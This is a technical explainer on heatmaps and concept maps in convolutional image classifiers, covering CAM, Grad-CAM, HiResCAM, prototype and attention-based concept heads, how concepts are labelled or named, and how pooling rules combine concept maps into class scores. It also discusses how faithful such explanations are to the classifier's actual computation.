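# Concept maps inside convolutional networks: how they are built, trained and combined, and whether they show what drives a prediction

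## Convolutional networks, heatmaps and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that gives a picture a score for each category it can choose from. For a photograph of a bird, it might score "black-billed cuckoo" above every other species and return that name. Such networks can be very accurate, but they do not supply a reason for the answer, because everything between the pixels and the name is arithmetic on unlabelled numbers.

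Researchers have tried to explain a network's predictions in two main ways. One is to draw a heatmap over the picture, brightest on the regions that supposedly mattered. The other is to describe the picture using recognisable features, called concepts, such as a curved beak or a red wing. Some networks are designed to do both. They contain learned detectors that each score one concept at every location in the image. The resulting maps are used to compute the class score and are also shown to the user as the explanation. It is harder to tell whether such an explanation is true of the network than whether it looks right, and much of this difficulty also arises with ordinary heatmaps.

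### From pixels to a class score

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds the products, and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it shifts the filter and repeats this with the same weights until it has covered the image. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge produces a large number wherever one appears. A function, usually the ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the result. The grid shrinks from layer to layer, so an image hundreds of pixels wide may end up as a grid of 14 by 14 locations.

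That last grid is the feature map. Each location holds a feature vector, a list of numbers with one entry per filter in the final convolutional layer, often several hundred or more. A channel is the grid of values for one entry across all locations, and it shows where one filter responded. Many papers call each channel a feature map instead. The receptive field of a location is the set of input pixels that can influence its vector. It grows with every layer, and in a deep network it can cover most of the picture.

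A 1×1 convolution is a filter whose window covers a single location. At every location, it computes a weighted sum of the channels in the feature vector, using the same weights each time. The output is a grid of the same height and width with one number per location, and each number depends only on the feature vector at that location.

To compute class scores from the grid, many networks first apply global average pooling, which averages each channel over all its locations. This leaves one number per channel, which records how strongly a filter responded overall but not where. A final linear layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these averages, using learned weights.

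### Two ways to draw a heatmap

The location information is easy to recover in a network that ends this way. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, did it by changing the order of two sums. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of locations, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the class score is

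$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The bracket on the right has one value per location. It is the class activation map, or CAM:

$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The weight $w^c_k$ is how much the response of filter $k$ counts for class $c$, or against it if the weight is negative. Training sets this weight, which is then the same for every image. The map is therefore the output of a 1×1 convolution that uses the weights of one class, and its average is exactly the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, which changes only the scale.) The familiar coloured heatmap is this map enlarged to the size of the image and laid over it.

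The maps located objects fairly well. Zhou and colleagues report that a GoogLeNet with this ending, trained without box annotations, had a top-5 error of 37.1% on the ImageNet localization benchmark, where a method must name an object and draw a box around it. AlexNet, an older network trained with box annotations, had an error of 34.2%. Using the method on an existing network meant removing its last layers and training the network further, and most networks lost a percentage point or two of classification accuracy.

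Grad-CAM removed the need for surgery. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the trained weight with one derived from gradients. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the class score would change if the value of channel $k$ at one location rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this sensitivity over all locations and uses the average as the weight of the whole channel:

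$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha^c_k$ measures roughly the same thing as $w^c_k$, namely how much channel $k$ matters for class $c$, but Grad-CAM computes it separately for each image and works for any convolutional network in which gradients can flow back to the feature map. The ReLU keeps only the locations where the weighted sum counts in favour of the class. When a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every location, and Grad-CAM produces the CAM map with the ReLU applied, up to a constant factor.

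### Where, but not what

Heatmaps of this kind have uncovered faults in networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it did worse on new pictures than on the search engine's own. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. Men appeared in 78% of the search engine's doctor pictures, and women in 93% of its nurse pictures. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

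But a bright patch on a head doesn't show whether the classifier used hair length, the jawline or a surgical cap. People looked at the maps, made the good guess that it had learned a gender stereotype, and then counted the training pictures. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally that a saliency map (another name for such a heatmap) may help a user see which parts of an image the classifier leaves out, but gives no information about what it does with the parts it uses.

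*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marks an area of the picture but does not explain the mistake. Fel, Picard and colleagues' method attributes the prediction mainly to two concepts, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Both make sense because pictures of shovels often show people clearing snow from a driveway.

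CRAFT extracts concepts from a trained network. It collects the network's internal activations on many image crops and factorizes them into a small number of recurring patterns. A person then names each pattern by looking at the crops that express it most strongly. Like Grad-CAM, CRAFT is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a network that was not designed to produce the explanation.

### Concepts inside the network

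The alternative is to build the concepts into the network. A concept head is a part of the network that scores one concept at every location of the feature map, and the grid of scores it produces for an image is a concept map. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), for instance, uses a single 1×1 convolution with one output channel per concept. It then pools each map into one number, the concept score, and passes these scores to a linear classifier. Each map shows where a named concept appears, and the network uses the maps to calculate the class.

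This design is a spatial version of an older one, the concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as $\hat y=f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into a short list of concept scores and $f$ predicts the class from that list alone. For a photo of a crow, $g$ might give a high score to "black wing" and a low one to "red breast", and $f$ would combine these with the other concept scores into a score for each species. A birdwatcher who disagrees about the wing can change its score and run $f$ again. If the predicted species changes, the wing score mattered. A heatmap can't be tested this way because it only depicts the calculation, so editing it wouldn't change the prediction.

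Most experiments on these networks use CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 visual attributes and the positions of 15 body parts. Researchers usually keep 112 of the attributes and give all images of a species the same attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this simplification.

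A bottleneck's accuracy depends on whether its two parts are trained separately or together. On CUB, with an Inception-v3 network as $g$, Koh and colleagues found a species error of 24.0% when $f$ was trained on the true concept labels and 24.3% when it was trained on the predictions of an already trained $g$. Training both parts jointly, which let the species labels influence the concept scores, reduced the error to 19.9%. An ordinary network without concepts had an error of 17.5%. Part of the gain from joint training may come from concept scores that measure their named concepts less closely, so the more accurate version does not necessarily give the better explanation.

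Building concepts into a network has a measurable advantage over looking for them afterwards. When the same researchers used linear probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations) to read the 112 attributes from the ordinary network, the probes got 9% of attribute labels wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck networks. Even an accurate probe would not show that the network uses an attribute, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the network's answer.

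In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that built-in explanations are faithful by design. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models. Many people took it for an explanation because it was part of the computation, until later work cast doubt on this.

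### Plausibility, localization and faithfulness

The same paper separates two properties that the field had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the network's output depends on. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. Asking people to rate explanations would not reveal this problem, because anyone who could tell whether the reason was the real one would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

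The requirement can be more concrete for heatmaps. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, an explanation should identify every image region that substantially influences the output and no others. A heatmap can therefore fail by omitting a region that has such an influence or by marking one that doesn't.

Localization, a third property and the easiest to measure, is how well a map matches the region that people annotated for the object or concept. One common test, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest point of the map falls inside that region. CUB is suited to such tests because it includes the locations of the beak and wings. But annotators mark what is in the photograph without knowing anything about the network. A high localization score therefore shows that the map matches people's judgment of where the bird is, which is much closer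 to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Consider a bird classifier that relies on the background. This is a realistic worry. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that in training each species always appeared against one type of place. At test time they reshuffled the pairing. An ordinary classifier then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, which means it had learned the places to a large extent. (Concept bottlenecks did better, at 48% to 50%, though hardly well.)

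Grad-CAM can highlight a region that doesn't affect the score when such a classifier ends in a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every location, instead of average pooling. Suppose the feature map has one channel and two locations, with the value 4 on the bird and 1 on the background. The class weight is 0 at the bird's location and 2 at the background's, so the score is $0\times4+2\times1=2$, all of it from the background. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 0 and 2, to get a channel weight of 1, so its map is also 4 on the bird and 1 on the background. The map is brightest on the bird, which counts as a hit in the pointing game and could reassure a viewer. But the score would stay at 2 if the bird's value were set to zero, and would fall to 0 if the background's value were.

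The numbers are invented but the mechanism is real. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced it to the averaging step. Their alternative multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing over channels:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the toy case, HiResCAM correctly gives 0 on the bird and 2 on the background. The HiResCAM paper proves that for any convolutional network ending in a single fully connected layer, the map reproduces the terms that add up to the class score. One of the paper's photographs shows a milder version of the pattern in the toy case. Grad-CAM suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had contributed.

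Heatmaps sometimes show that a classifier is using the background. On Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs most water birds with water and most land birds with land, *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) shows Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 highlighting the background. A ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so the averaging error cannot arise there. But the map is exact only for locations in the feature map, and each location may depend on pixels far outside the highlighted patch.

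In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that improves localization also improves faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours in MRI slices, adding a penalty that makes Grad-CAM maps move consistently when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose brightest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and one training seed, so it cannot establish how the two properties relate in general, but it is enough to show that one can't simply be inferred from the other.

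Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to move their saliency onto the regions that experts had marked as important. The networks generalized better to shifted test data, but the size of the improvement corresponded only weakly to how far the saliency had moved. The paper suggests one possible reason, which is that the cause of poor generalization may not always have a specific location in the image. For example, a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter changes the tumour as well as the area around it, so a map that highlights only the tumour would look the same whether the network was using the tumour's shape or its brightness.

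## How a concept head turns image features into a concept map

A network with $M$ concepts turns a feature map with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $D$ channels into $M$ concept maps, each $H$ by $W$. Most concept heads compute the score at each location as a weighted sum of the feature vector's entries, as the vector's similarity to a stored vector, or as its match with a learned query.

A tiny feature map is enough to compare these methods. It has four locations and two channels, and its feature vectors are

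$$F_1=(3,0),\quad F_2=(1,1),\quad F_3=(0,2),\quad F_4=(0,1).$$

Suppose the first channel responds to yellow feathers and the second to stripes. Channels in a real network rarely have such clear meanings, so concept heads have to combine them.

### A weighted sum at each location

The simplest head is a 1×1 convolution. With learned weights $w_k$ for concept $k$, and sometimes a learned constant $b_k$, its score at location $u$ is

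$$m_k(u)=w_k^\top F_u+b_k.$$

Without a constant, the filter $(1,0)$ for yellow gives the concept map $[3,1,0,0]$, and the filter $(0,1)$ for stripes gives $[0,1,2,1]$. The yellow map is highest at the first location and the stripes map at the third. Both maps are positive at the second location because its vector contains some of each feature. A filter can also use a negative weight so that a channel lowers the concept's score. For example, the filter $(1,-1)$ gives $[3,0,-2,-1]$, a score for yellow feathers without stripes.

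*MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) used this head to explain existing networks. Its concept map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x*\theta)$, where $x$ is the feature map and $\theta$ holds the weights. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The paper calls the operation a "1D convolution" but describes a 1×1 convolution. Each class has its own filters. In the main experiment, a VGG network had to recognise ten kinds of animal, with ten concepts for each, so there were 100 filters.

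MACE attaches these filters to the side of a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. Further layers turn each map into a list of 32 numbers, estimate how much the concept counts for or against the class, and are trained to reproduce the output of the frozen network's next layer. For one picture of a wolf, only one "fox" concept, apparently the legs, counted in favour of fox. That is more specific than a heatmap that highlights the whole animal for both wolf and fox. But the frozen network computes its answer without the concept maps, so they explain that answer only as well as the added layers imitate the network.

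Later designs compute the prediction from the output of the same kind of filter. Benou and Riklin Raviv's head has no constant, so it learns $D$ weights per concept, as many as a concept bottleneck that produces no maps. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply a filter with a constant to a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector, called a patch token, for each. Their transformer produces a 16 by 16 grid of tokens with 1,024 numbers each, so each concept needs 1,025 learned numbers.

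Concept scores can also weight features during pooling. *LAP* (Ghavami Modegh, Salimi and colleagues, 2022) places "concept scoring heads" inside the pooling layers of a convolutional network. Each head scores every location for one concept chosen by experts, and a sigmoid function keeps the score between 0 and 1. The layer merges the concept maps into one, for instance by taking the highest score at each location, and uses the merged map to weight each feature vector in the pooled average. The next layer therefore receives features rather than concept scores, so the design is not a concept bottleneck.

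A weighted sum has one awkward property, which is that it depends on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction:

$$w_k^\top F_u=\|w_k\|\,\|F_u\|\cos\theta.$$

The vectors $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ point the same way, yet the stripe filter gives the first twice the score. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of both the feature vector and the filter, so it would give the stripe map $[0,\,0.71,\,1,\,1]$. If a feature vector's length reflects how clearly the stripes are visible, the weighted sum is the better choice because it keeps that information.

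Saralajew and colleagues found signs that concept scores often reflect the length of the feature vector. In a standard concept bottleneck trained on the CUB bird dataset, longer vectors tended to produce more concept scores close to their maximum (correlation 0.575). Normalizing the vectors stopped this, but species accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the classifier had been relying on vector length.

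Cosine scoring also makes it hard for one feature vector to match two concepts at once, such as the colour and the pattern of the same wing, because the vector cannot point in two very different directions. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this problem by projecting the features separately for each concept before the comparison. On a ResNet-50, this raised concept accuracy from 82.5% to 95.8%.

### Similarity to a stored vector

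ProtoPNet, the network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, replaces the filter with a prototype. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of $D$ numbers, like a filter, but the head measures how far each feature vector is from it. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone (the network that supplies the features) gives a grid of 7 by 7 locations. The head computes the squared distance between the prototype and the vector at each location, then converts it to a similarity:

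$$s_j(u)=\log\frac{\|F_u-p_j\|^2+1}{\|F_u-p_j\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. When the two vectors are identical, the similarity is at its maximum, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. When they are far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the similarity is close to 0. Some later papers use the plain distance instead of its square. The output is again one 7 by 7 map per prototype, and the highest value in the map is the concept score.

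For the prototype $(0,1)$, the squared distances from the four toy vectors are 10, 1, 1 and 0. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, these give the map $[0.10,\,0.69,\,0.69,\,9.21]$. The map is brightest at the fourth location, the only exact match, whereas the linear filter with the same numbers was brightest at the third, where stripes are strongest. The prototype scores the third location the same as the mixed patch at the second, because too much of a feature counts as a mismatch just as too little does. The toy example exaggerates the distances, since ProtoPNet first squeezes every feature to between 0 and 1, but the steep peak near an exact match comes from the formula itself.

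In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

A step called projection makes it possible to show prototypes to the user. After a round of ordinary training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of the same class. Each prototype is then the vector at one location in a real photograph, and the user can see the corresponding patch next to the new image. The explanation amounts to "this part of the bird looks like that part of that bird". ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB, from species labels and pictures cropped to the bird, without part labels.

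The formula guarantees only that two vectors are close. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) points out that the explanation also assumes that two patches have similar vectors exactly when they look alike to a person. Training a network to separate species does not ensure this. If the network gives a sparrow's eye and a patch of gravel similar vectors, the head will report a match, and a user will look for a resemblance that isn't there.

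Most of the successors listed in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) keep the comparison but change other parts of the method. For example, ProtoPShare merges prototypes with similar meanings, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. Both need fewer prototypes than the original. The idea has since been applied to concept bottlenecks. ProtoCBM, which Yan and colleagues compare with their own network, predicts named concepts from local prototype matches.

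### A learned query

BotCL, short for Bottleneck Concept Learner, borrows its head from attention, the mechanism by which a network computes how strongly one vector should draw on each of several others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, give each concept $\kappa$ a learned vector $c_\kappa$ and match it against all locations of the feature map:

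$$a_\kappa=\phi\big(Q(c_\kappa)^\top K(F')\big).$$

The head first adds to each feature vector a code for its position in the grid, which turns the feature map $F$ into $F'$. Next, two small three-layer networks, $Q$ and $K$, turn the concept vector into a query and the feature vectors into keys, respectively. The head then multiplies the query with every key, which gives one raw score per location. Finally, $\phi$ converts the raw scores into attention values between 0 and 1, which form the concept map $a_\kappa$.

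After training, the query is the same list of numbers for every image. The head therefore applies a linear filter to the transformed features, followed by $\phi$. It differs from a 1×1 convolution on the original features in two ways. The transformation $K$ is not linear, so a query can pick out combinations of features that no weighted sum of the original features could. The position code also means that the same feature vector can get different scores in different parts of the image.

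The choice of $\phi$ matters more than it might seem. In a transformer, attention values usually add up to 1 across locations. According to the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), $\phi$ is just a sigmoid for photographs, applied to each location separately. For handwritten digits it also makes the concepts compete with each other at each location, because strokes are less likely to overlap than colours and textures are. In neither case must one concept's values add up to a fixed total, and BotCL depends on this freedom, because the total is what it passes on:

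$$t_\kappa=\tanh\Big(\sum_u a_\kappa(u)\Big).$$

Tanh keeps the concept score below 1. If the concept map's values had to add up to 1 across locations, every concept in every image would score $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$, and the classifier could learn nothing from these scores.

On the toy feature map, suppose that $Q$ and $K$ change nothing and that there is no position code. The query $(0,1)$ then gives the raw scores $[0,1,2,1]$, the same as the linear filter, and the sigmoid turns them into $[0.50,\,0.73,\,0.88,\,0.73]$. The first location has no stripes, but its raw score of zero still becomes an attention value of 0.50, which is added to the total. On a 7 by 7 grid, 49 such locations would push the score to its maximum. For an absent concept to score below 0.1, its average attention has to fall to about 0.002. This takes a raw score of roughly $-6$ almost everywhere, so the head must learn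 during training to give strongly negative scores to everything that is not the concept.

The classifier is a single linear layer that receives only the scores $t_\kappa$. These measure how much attention each concept gets, but not where that attention falls or which features are there. BotCL also computes a sum of the feature vectors weighted by attention, $v_\kappa=Fa_\kappa$, but uses it only in the training losses, which push each concept to look similar across images and different from other concepts.

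If a query attends equally to a yellow head and a black head, the two birds have different $v_\kappa$ but the same $t_\kappa$, so the classifier cannot use this concept to tell them apart. Colour can affect the prediction only if some query attends more to one colour than to the other. BotCL seems to have learned such a query on CUB. Wang and colleagues took a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, set the score of a concept centred on the head to zero, and retrieved the training pictures with the most similar remaining scores. More black-headed birds appeared. When they removed a concept centred on the feet, the top eight pictures stayed the same, so the network made little use of that concept to distinguish this bird from others, even though its map of the feet was sensible.

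The amount of attention can also reflect how much of the image a concept covers, which a user who reads $t_\kappa$ as "the concept is there" would miss. A concept that covers half the image collects more attention than one that covers a single location. When the researchers increased a penalty that forces scores towards 0 or 1, accuracy fell, and they suggest that the scores had been encoding the area each concept occupies.

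*Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification* (2025), the main successor to BotCL, keeps the query but adds a 1×1 convolution with normalization and a ReLU before the attention step. It also changes the training, but the classifier still uses only the concept scores.

### Concepts that training discovers

In a real network, the concept that a filter, prototype or query detects depends on the signal that trained it, and none of these formulas determines it. Even the weights $(0,1)$ detect stripes only because the second channel does.

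MACE, ProtoPNet and BotCL need no concept labels. They learn whatever patterns help with the task and satisfy their training losses, so adding a concept takes almost no extra work at first. The learned concepts have no names, however, so someone has to work out later what each one means. ProtoPNet supplies an example patch to help with this, but a patch showing a striped yellow wing does not reveal whether the concept is the stripes, the yellow or the wing.

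Wang and colleagues measured how hard it is to name the concepts. They showed people the images on which a BotCL concept scored highest, with its attention maps, and asked them to choose words from a fixed list of body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds. On CUB, 87% of responses found something consistent to name, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Agreement on the words was lower. On a scale where 1 means that every pair of participants chose the same words, BotCL scored 0.53, hand-marked regions 0.60 and scribbles 0.20. BotCL looks somewhat better than it should in this comparison because even the hand-marked regions scored poorly. The low agreement also means that people could explain the same map differently.

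Some discovered concepts may have no single name. On artificial images made of simple shapes, where the right answer is known, a BotCL concept usually covered several shapes. The designer must also choose the number of concepts in advance. With more concepts, each tends to be finer-grained, but training fails with 300 or more, according to the supplementary materials.

### Concepts from human labels

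Training on human labels avoids the naming problem because each concept is named before training starts. The head for "curved beak" trains on pictures that people have marked as showing a curved beak or not. This takes a lot of labelling work. CUB required almost 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, one for every attribute in every image.

Only one worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each image. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues derived the usual species-wide labels by majority vote and dropped attributes that remained in too few species. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the original judgements on only about 82% of image and attribute pairs, and on just 84% when they included only the judgements the workers were most certain about.

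Some of the disagreement is worker error, such as tail attributes marked in a photograph that shows only the head. Much of it comes from the vote, which gives every image of a species the same labels. A sparrow with its legs hidden in the grass still gets its species' leg colour, and where males and females differ, the labels leave out the less common plumage. A head trained on these labels has to predict leg colours that aren't visible, which it can do only by recognising the species from something else in the picture.

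Labels of this kind also don't show where the attribute is. A head trained to predict whether a picture contains a curved beak may produce a map that is active on any region that helps to predict the label. Teaching it the location requires outlines or boxes for the parts, which Yan and colleagues describe as costly. They use such regions during training but try to annotate only a small share of the images.

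### Concepts named by a vision-language model

Benou and Riklin Raviv's SALF-CBM (Spatially-Aware and Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model) gets both its concept names and its training signal from other AI models. Its head is a plain 1×1 convolution, so almost everything new about the network is in how the head gets its concepts.

The first step is to ask GPT, a language model, for phrases describing the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. An automatic filter then removes phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or to each other, or missing from the training images. This left 370 concepts for CUB, 2,544 for Places365 (a collection of scenes), and 4,741 for ImageNet.

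Next, the method uses CLIP to locate each concept in the training images. CLIP is a vision-language model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length and places a picture near the phrases that describe it. It gives one vector for a whole picture, but drawing a red circle on the picture shifts that vector towards whatever is inside the circle. The researchers move a circle over a 7 by 7 grid, which makes 49 marked copies of each image, and compute the cosine similarity between every copy and every phrase. This produces a 7 by 7 map of CLIP scores for each image and concept.

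The last step trains the 1×1 convolution to produce similar maps from the features of an existing network. The trained network then classifies new pictures without CLIP or GPT.

The training loss measures similarity separately for each concept and location. It takes the head's scores across all training images and the corresponding CLIP scores, subtracts the mean from each list, cubes every entry so that strong matches dominate, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. The loss therefore compares different images at the same location and never directly compares two locations in one image, which is the comparison a user makes when looking at a heatmap. Contrast within a map arises indirectly, because the same filter is applied at every location.

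SALF-CBM loses little or no accuracy compared with the original backbone. With a sparse classifier, which uses only a few concepts per class, SALF-CBM on a ResNet-50 reached 75.3% on ImageNet and 46.7% on Places365. The backbone with an equally sparse classifier reached 74.4% and 38.5%, and Label-Free CBM, an earlier method that uses CLIP without maps, reached 72.0% and 43.7%. On CUB, with a ResNet-18, both bottlenecks reached about 74.3%, compared with 76.0% for the backbone. Without the sparsity requirement, SALF-CBM stayed within a percentage point of the backbone on all three datasets.

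These numbers are weaker evidence about the concepts than they appear to be. A ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048 entries, so 4,741 weighted sums of those entries can preserve everything it contains, whatever the concepts are called. It is therefore not very surprising that the bottleneck matches the backbone's accuracy. The bottleneck fell slightly behind with either classifier on only one dataset, where 370 concepts have to summarise the 512 entries of a ResNet-18 feature vector.

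The evidence for the maps comes from a segmentation test on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. SALF-CBM's maps assigned 76.9% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 73.0% for the next best heatmap method and 71.3% for Grad-CAM. They ranked second on mean average precision. But the researchers replaced the concept list with one phrase per class for this test, "An image of a" followed by the class name. The result therefore shows that the head can find a whole goose, but not whether a map for a goose's beak lands on the beak.

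In a user study, 25 people saw the five pictures that scored highest on a concept and rated how well the concept's name described what the pictures had in common. SALF-CBM's concepts got higher ratings than individual units of an ordinary ResNet-50 that an automatic method had named. The participants did not judge where the maps located the concept.

Names that come from a language model can also be misleading. In one of Benou and Riklin Raviv's examples, the network mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. The researchers raised the values of two concept maps, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", in the region of the lights, and the prediction became correct. The edit shows that the maps feed the classifier. But a photograph cannot show an ability to change colour, so the second map's filter must respond to something else, presumably the look of objects that tend to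 have that ability.

Localization is another weakness. The red circle leaves the rest of the image visible, which Benou and Riklin Raviv consider an advantage because CLIP keeps the global context. But the score for a circled beak can then reflect the rest of the bird, and the head is trained to reproduce that score.

Later methods still use a vision-language model, but to supervise different things. *Concept-SAE* (2025) uses such a model to label whether each concept is present in a picture, then trains its head to output a presence score and a mask showing where the concept is. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object that SALF-CBM replaces the original classifier with a new one, so it no longer explains the network people are using. Their method, LAD, reuses the red-circle maps but leaves the original classifier frozen.

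LAD treats the feature map as a sum of concepts, each a map multiplied by a direction. In the toy example, the maps $[3,1,0,0]$ and $[0,1,2,1]$ with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ rebuild every feature vector exactly. At the second location, for instance, $1\times(1,0)+1\times(0,1)=(1,1)$. LAD fixes the maps for 25 phrases per class at CLIP's values and finds the directions that best rebuild the frozen network's features. For a new image, it keeps these directions and solves for the maps. The concept names therefore come from CLIP, but the maps that users see come from the network's own features. In pictures of electric guitars, the map for "maple neck" highlighted the neck each time, whereas the leading unnamed factor of a competing method highlighted different parts in different pictures.

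Other methods learn the concepts during training and use CLIP to name them afterwards. *CFM* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, on the patch tokens of CLIP's vision transformer. Each dictionary entry gets a map, and CLIP's text encoder can match the entry with a phrase. The match can be wrong if it is based on whole images. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to licence plates but is labelled "car", because a car surrounds nearly every plate. To prevent this, it compares the feature's map with CLIP similarities computed for each patch, so that the name has to fit the place where the feature responds.

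## How concept maps are combined into a class score and one attention map

The concept heads produce maps, and pooling reduces each map to a concept score. The classifier usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of these concept scores. To show the user a combined map for the class, the network applies the same weights to the unpooled concept maps and adds them up. Papers often call the result an attention map. Because the class score and the combined map use the same concept maps and weights, whether the map correctly accounts for the score depends mostly on the pooling rule.

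### Mean, maximum, top-k and tanh

In the example with four locations, the yellow map was $[3,1,0,0]$ and the stripes map was $[0,1,2,1]$. Mean pooling gives both concepts a score of 1. The mean depends on the size of the responding area as well as the strength of the response, so a small part can get a low score even if its response is strong. On a 7 by 7 grid, a beak that scores 9.8 at one location and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.2, the same as a faint response of 0.2 everywhere.

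Maximum pooling keeps only the highest value, so yellow scores 3 and stripes score 2. ProtoPNet uses this rule, which works well for detecting whether a part occurs anywhere in the picture. The drawback is that the lower values have no effect on the score.

Zhou and colleagues argued for mean pooling because every location that responds raises the mean, so training encourages the network to respond to the whole object rather than to one distinctive part, as maximum pooling does. In their ImageNet test, GoogLeNet's top-5 localization error was 43.0% with mean pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling, while classification performance was about equal. This modestly supports their argument, but it concerns how much of an object the map covers, not what the score depends on.

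Top-k pooling averages the $k$ highest values, a compromise between maximum and average pooling. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used it in *IAIA-BL*, which adapts ProtoPNet to classify the edges of breast masses in mammograms. Their VGG-16 backbone produces a 14 by 14 grid, and they average the top 5% of values, which is nine of the 196. Setting $k=1$ would restore ProtoPNet's maximum pooling. They report that the change improved performance dramatically. One likely reason is that under maximum pooling, each training image sends a gradient through only the highest-scoring location, so a single noisy location can misdirect training.

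BotCL sums the attention values and applies tanh to get a score. The stripes query produced attention values of $[0.50,0.73,0.88,0.73]$, which add up to 2.84 and give a score of 0.993. A yellow query would produce $[0.95,0.73,0.50,0.50]$, which add up to 2.68 and give a score of 0.991.

Suppose a class has a weight of 2 for yellow and −1 for stripes, with no constant term. The same image then gets these scores:

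| Pooling rule | Yellow | Stripes | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean of the top two | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Tanh of summed attention | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

A higher score in this table is not a better one, because a trained classifier would adapt its weights to the rule.

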